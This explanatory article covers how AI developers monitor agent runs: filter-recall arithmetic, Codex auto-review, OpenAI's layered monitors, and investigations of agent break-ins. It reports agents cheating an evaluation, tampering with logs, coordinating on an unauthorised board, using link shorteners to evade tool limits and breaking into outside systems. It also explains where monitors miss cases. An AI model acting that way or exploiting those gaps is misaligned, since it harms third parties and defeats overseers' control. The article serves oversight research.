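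| Result per day | Filter, then strong model | Strong model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the strong model reads | 5,170 | 100,000 |
| Cost | $2,685 | $50,000 |
| Misbehaving runs found | 171 | 190 |
| False alarms | About 100 | 1,996 |

The filter cuts the cost by about 95% and removes most of the false alarms, but 19 fewer bad runs are found. These figures assume that the strong model is as accurate on flagged runs as on others. But the acceptable runs that the filter flags are the ones that look suspicious, so the strong model would probably raise more than 100 false alarms.

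The combined recall is

R = R₁ × R₂,

where R₁ is the filter's recall and R₂ is the strong model's recall on the bad runs it receives. Here that is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. Since R₂ can't exceed 1, R can't exceed R₁. The filter discards 20 bad runs and the strong model overlooks another nine, so a perfect strong model would recover only the nine.

*Agent-Sentry*'s results show the same limit. With the language model removed, the layers that need little compute blocked 96.3% of attacks in the runs they could decide, compared with 96.8% for the complete system. Those layers had therefore probably allowed most of the attacks that the complete system missed, without sending them to the language model.

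A company can't see this loss in its alerts, because the discarded runs produce none, but it can measure the loss by having people review a random sample of unflagged runs. In the example, 94,830 runs a day go unflagged, and 20 of them, about 0.02%, are bad. A sample of 1,000 would contain no bad runs about 81% of the time. Finding none would show only that the true share is probably below 0.3%, or about 280 runs a day, which is more than the total number of bad runs in the example.

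The company could instead review 1,000 unflagged runs every day for a month. It would expect to find about six bad ones. Each would represent roughly 95 unflagged runs, so the company would estimate that the filter missed about 570 bad runs, when the true number is 600. With only six cases, the plausible range is still wide, from about 210 to 1,240. The filter catches 5,400 bad runs in that month, so its estimated recall would be somewhere between 81% and 96%.

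The strong model could not replace the human reviewers here. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it would wrongly flag about 600 of the 30,000 sampled runs, a hundred times the number of real cases. Using it to select which sampled runs people read would reduce their work, but the estimate would leave out any cases the model missed.

### Reviewing only actions with wider consequences

A company can also choose which actions to review by how much damage they could do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this in Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit files in a specified folder and run local commands. Anything beyond those limits, such as most network calls, used to require the user's approval. In the new mode, a separate agent approves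 or denies these actions.

In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. It therefore interrupted the user three times instead of 720, although the ratio depends on the work and on the sandbox's settings.

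Fewer interruptions can also improve security. Trębacz and colleagues point out that users who tire of approval requests switch to an unrestricted mode where nothing checks the agent's actions.

The sandbox here determines which actions reach the reviewer, so it also limits what the reviewer can catch. If an agent edits a failing test to make it pass, it changes a file inside the permitted folder, and the reviewer would never receive that edit. Anthropic's auto mode originally had the same gap. Review at the boundary is meant to catch dangerous actions, so a company that also worries about reward hacking needs a detector that examines the work done inside the sandbox.

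### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI checks its own employees' use of agents separately. In March 2026, it described a monitor for internal coding agents that reviewed interactions after each session had ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). GPT-5.4 Thinking read the tool calls and the agent's reasoning, looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or company rules, and passed suspicious cases to people.

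OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. More serious cases reached a human reviewer within 30 minutes. This is fast for an audit, but an agent can upload a file in seconds. The system could therefore limit the damage but seldom prevent it.

The monitor had found agents trying to upload files to the public internet and calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. OpenAI attributed much of the misbehaviour to agents being too eager to finish the user's task, and had found no real case of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. This is only weak evidence that the agents weren't sandbagging, because sandbagging is much harder to detect than an unauthorised upload.

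This design uses a strong model to check nearly every run, with no cheap filter to discard some first. OpenAI can afford this more easily than its customers can, since it runs its own models. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share the agent's faults, or even conceal its misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers said that for this reason they also ran other monitors, including older models, on each run.

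By October, OpenAI had a system with more levels. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as follows:

- **Layer 0:** activation probes.
- **Layer 1:** a model that reviews the agent's behaviour.
- **Layer 2:** an investigative agent.
- **Layer 3:** automated investigation.
- **Human response:** people decide what to do.

The stated aim is for people to intervene before an incident escalates, so a review after the session would come too late. Probes can warn people earlier because they can score activity while the model is still working. The later layers of checking probably cost more per case, since an investigating agent has to take several steps, while a reviewer can give a verdict in one call.

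If the probes alone decided which runs the reviewer reads, the whole system's recall could be no higher than theirs, as in the worked example. OpenAI seems to have avoided this limit, at least for GPT-6 Astra. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company introduced "universal monitoring of full trajectories, including chains of thought" for that model.

OpenAI evaluates the system partly with recorded incidents and partly by auditing current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are useful for checking that a new version still catches known failures, but they include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. An audit of ordinary traffic can also find kinds of misbehaviour that every layer has missed, if it includes runs that raised no alarm.

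OpenAI also uses monitoring results to measure how well its models behave. *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. A monitor that misses misbehaviour would therefore also make the model look better aligned than it is.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goodfire, the agents were looking for ways to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about this at the time.

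OpenAI later asked outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, although each worked in its own sandbox. Summarising the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the ExploitGym benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

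It is more likely that OpenAI's monitoring did not adequately cover the runs in this incident than that a monitor checked them and found nothing wrong. The system OpenAI described in March covered standard internal deployments of coding agents, whereas these agents were working on an evaluation. After the incident, Lehane listed expanded monitoring of training and evaluations in which models use tools among the company's new safeguards. The incident therefore does little to show that monitors miss serious misbehaviour in the runs they check.

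The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If c is the share of misbehaving runs that a detector checks, and R is its recall on those runs, then

share of all misbehaving runs caught = c × R.

A detector with 95% recall that checks half of the misbehaving runs catches 47.5% of the total. Raising its recall to 99% would increase that to only 49.5%, whereas checking every run would increase it to 95%. OpenAI's figure of 99.9% applied to internal coding traffic, not to agents in evaluations.

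The agents also left long traces with their original reasoning, from which the investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened. In METR's tests, language models detected reward hacking better than the other kinds of misbehaviour tested. A monitor might still not have stopped the hack, since someone would have had to notice the alarm and act on it. But four hours passed before the agents had a general cheat, and the effort continued for days, so even a fairly slow review could have helped.

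A monitor that reads one trace at a time might flag a suspicious post on the message board but miss that hundreds of other agents are contributing to the same plan. Finding this coordination would require a detector that compares runs, or an investigator who compares them after the first alarm.

### METR's investigation

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Hall and Thompson, the material the three had to deal with included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read them all.

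The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. They repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise the agents' processing limit, from 40 million tokens per minute to 180 million and finally 400 million. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of model calls, or roughly $300 per transcript, although the total also covers work on the message board. By comparison, SAURON, the system that checks every claim against its source, costs about $3 per run, and the plain prompt in She and colleagues' tests costs a third of a cent.

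These prices are for different tasks. The plain prompt checks one short case, while METR's investigators wanted to know how the agents had reasoned and worked together over a week. $300 is too much to spend on reviewing a routine email, but it is reasonable for understanding a break-in at another company.

The investigators warned in their report that they had delegated the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", which may have made errors that nobody caught. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often "uncritically" adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. If an agent had described its cheating as a legitimate test of the scoring system, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol might have repeated that description as fact. The investigators also had no reliable protection against AI analysts that deliberately misled them, and thought the analysts' biases had probably influenced their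 own impressions.

These warnings affect some findings more than others. An investigator can check a claim that an agent altered a log by opening the transcript at the relevant point. A claim about what most of the agents intended depends on thousands of judgements by the AI analysts, and a person can check only a few of them. A system like SAURON would help with checking the first kind of claim, but it can't ensure that a broad summary is fair.

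Fortune notes that OpenAI also restricted the investigation to the week in July when many of the key events took place, while OpenAI's own 37-page report covers the period before the attack and the days after it. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted in their report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

METR's investigators knew which week to examine, but Anthropic had to find out whether similar incidents had occurred anywhere in its records. In July 2026, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It found three cases of a model breaking into another organisation's real systems.

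Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it came across the missing set and found a fourth incident in it, from January. As with the Hugging Face incident, the problem was coverage, because the January transcript had never been in the group under review.

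Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training and from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It divided the work much as in the worked example:

1. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

Reviewing everything would have required about 52 times as many checks. At METR's $300 per transcript, reviewing even the 9.2 million selected would have cost nearly $2.8 billion, so a search on this scale has to review each transcript much less thoroughly.

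The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding known cases is a sensible test, but four are too few to establish the search's recall. A search that finds only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also took place in evaluations built by the same outside partner and involved the same kind of mistake. Evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. An incident that arose differently might be harder to recognise.

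The initial scan works well for this question because a model can hardly break into an outside system over the internet without leaving some trace of a connection. It would be a poor filter for other misbehaviour, such as editing its own tests or deleting a user's files, because a model can do these things without contacting any outside address. Transcripts of such behaviour could be among the roughly 472 million that Claude never reviewed. Anthropic's result is good evidence that serious break-ins were rare in these records, but it doesn't measure how common misbehaviour is in general.

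In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases that Anthropic considers much less severe than the four break-ins. Models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data behind a fee or an access token. Others had used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved the websites of US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. It reports that the known cases had minimal effect. Several of these actions could look like ordinary web use in a quick scan, since submitting a form is misbehaviour only when nobody has authorised it.
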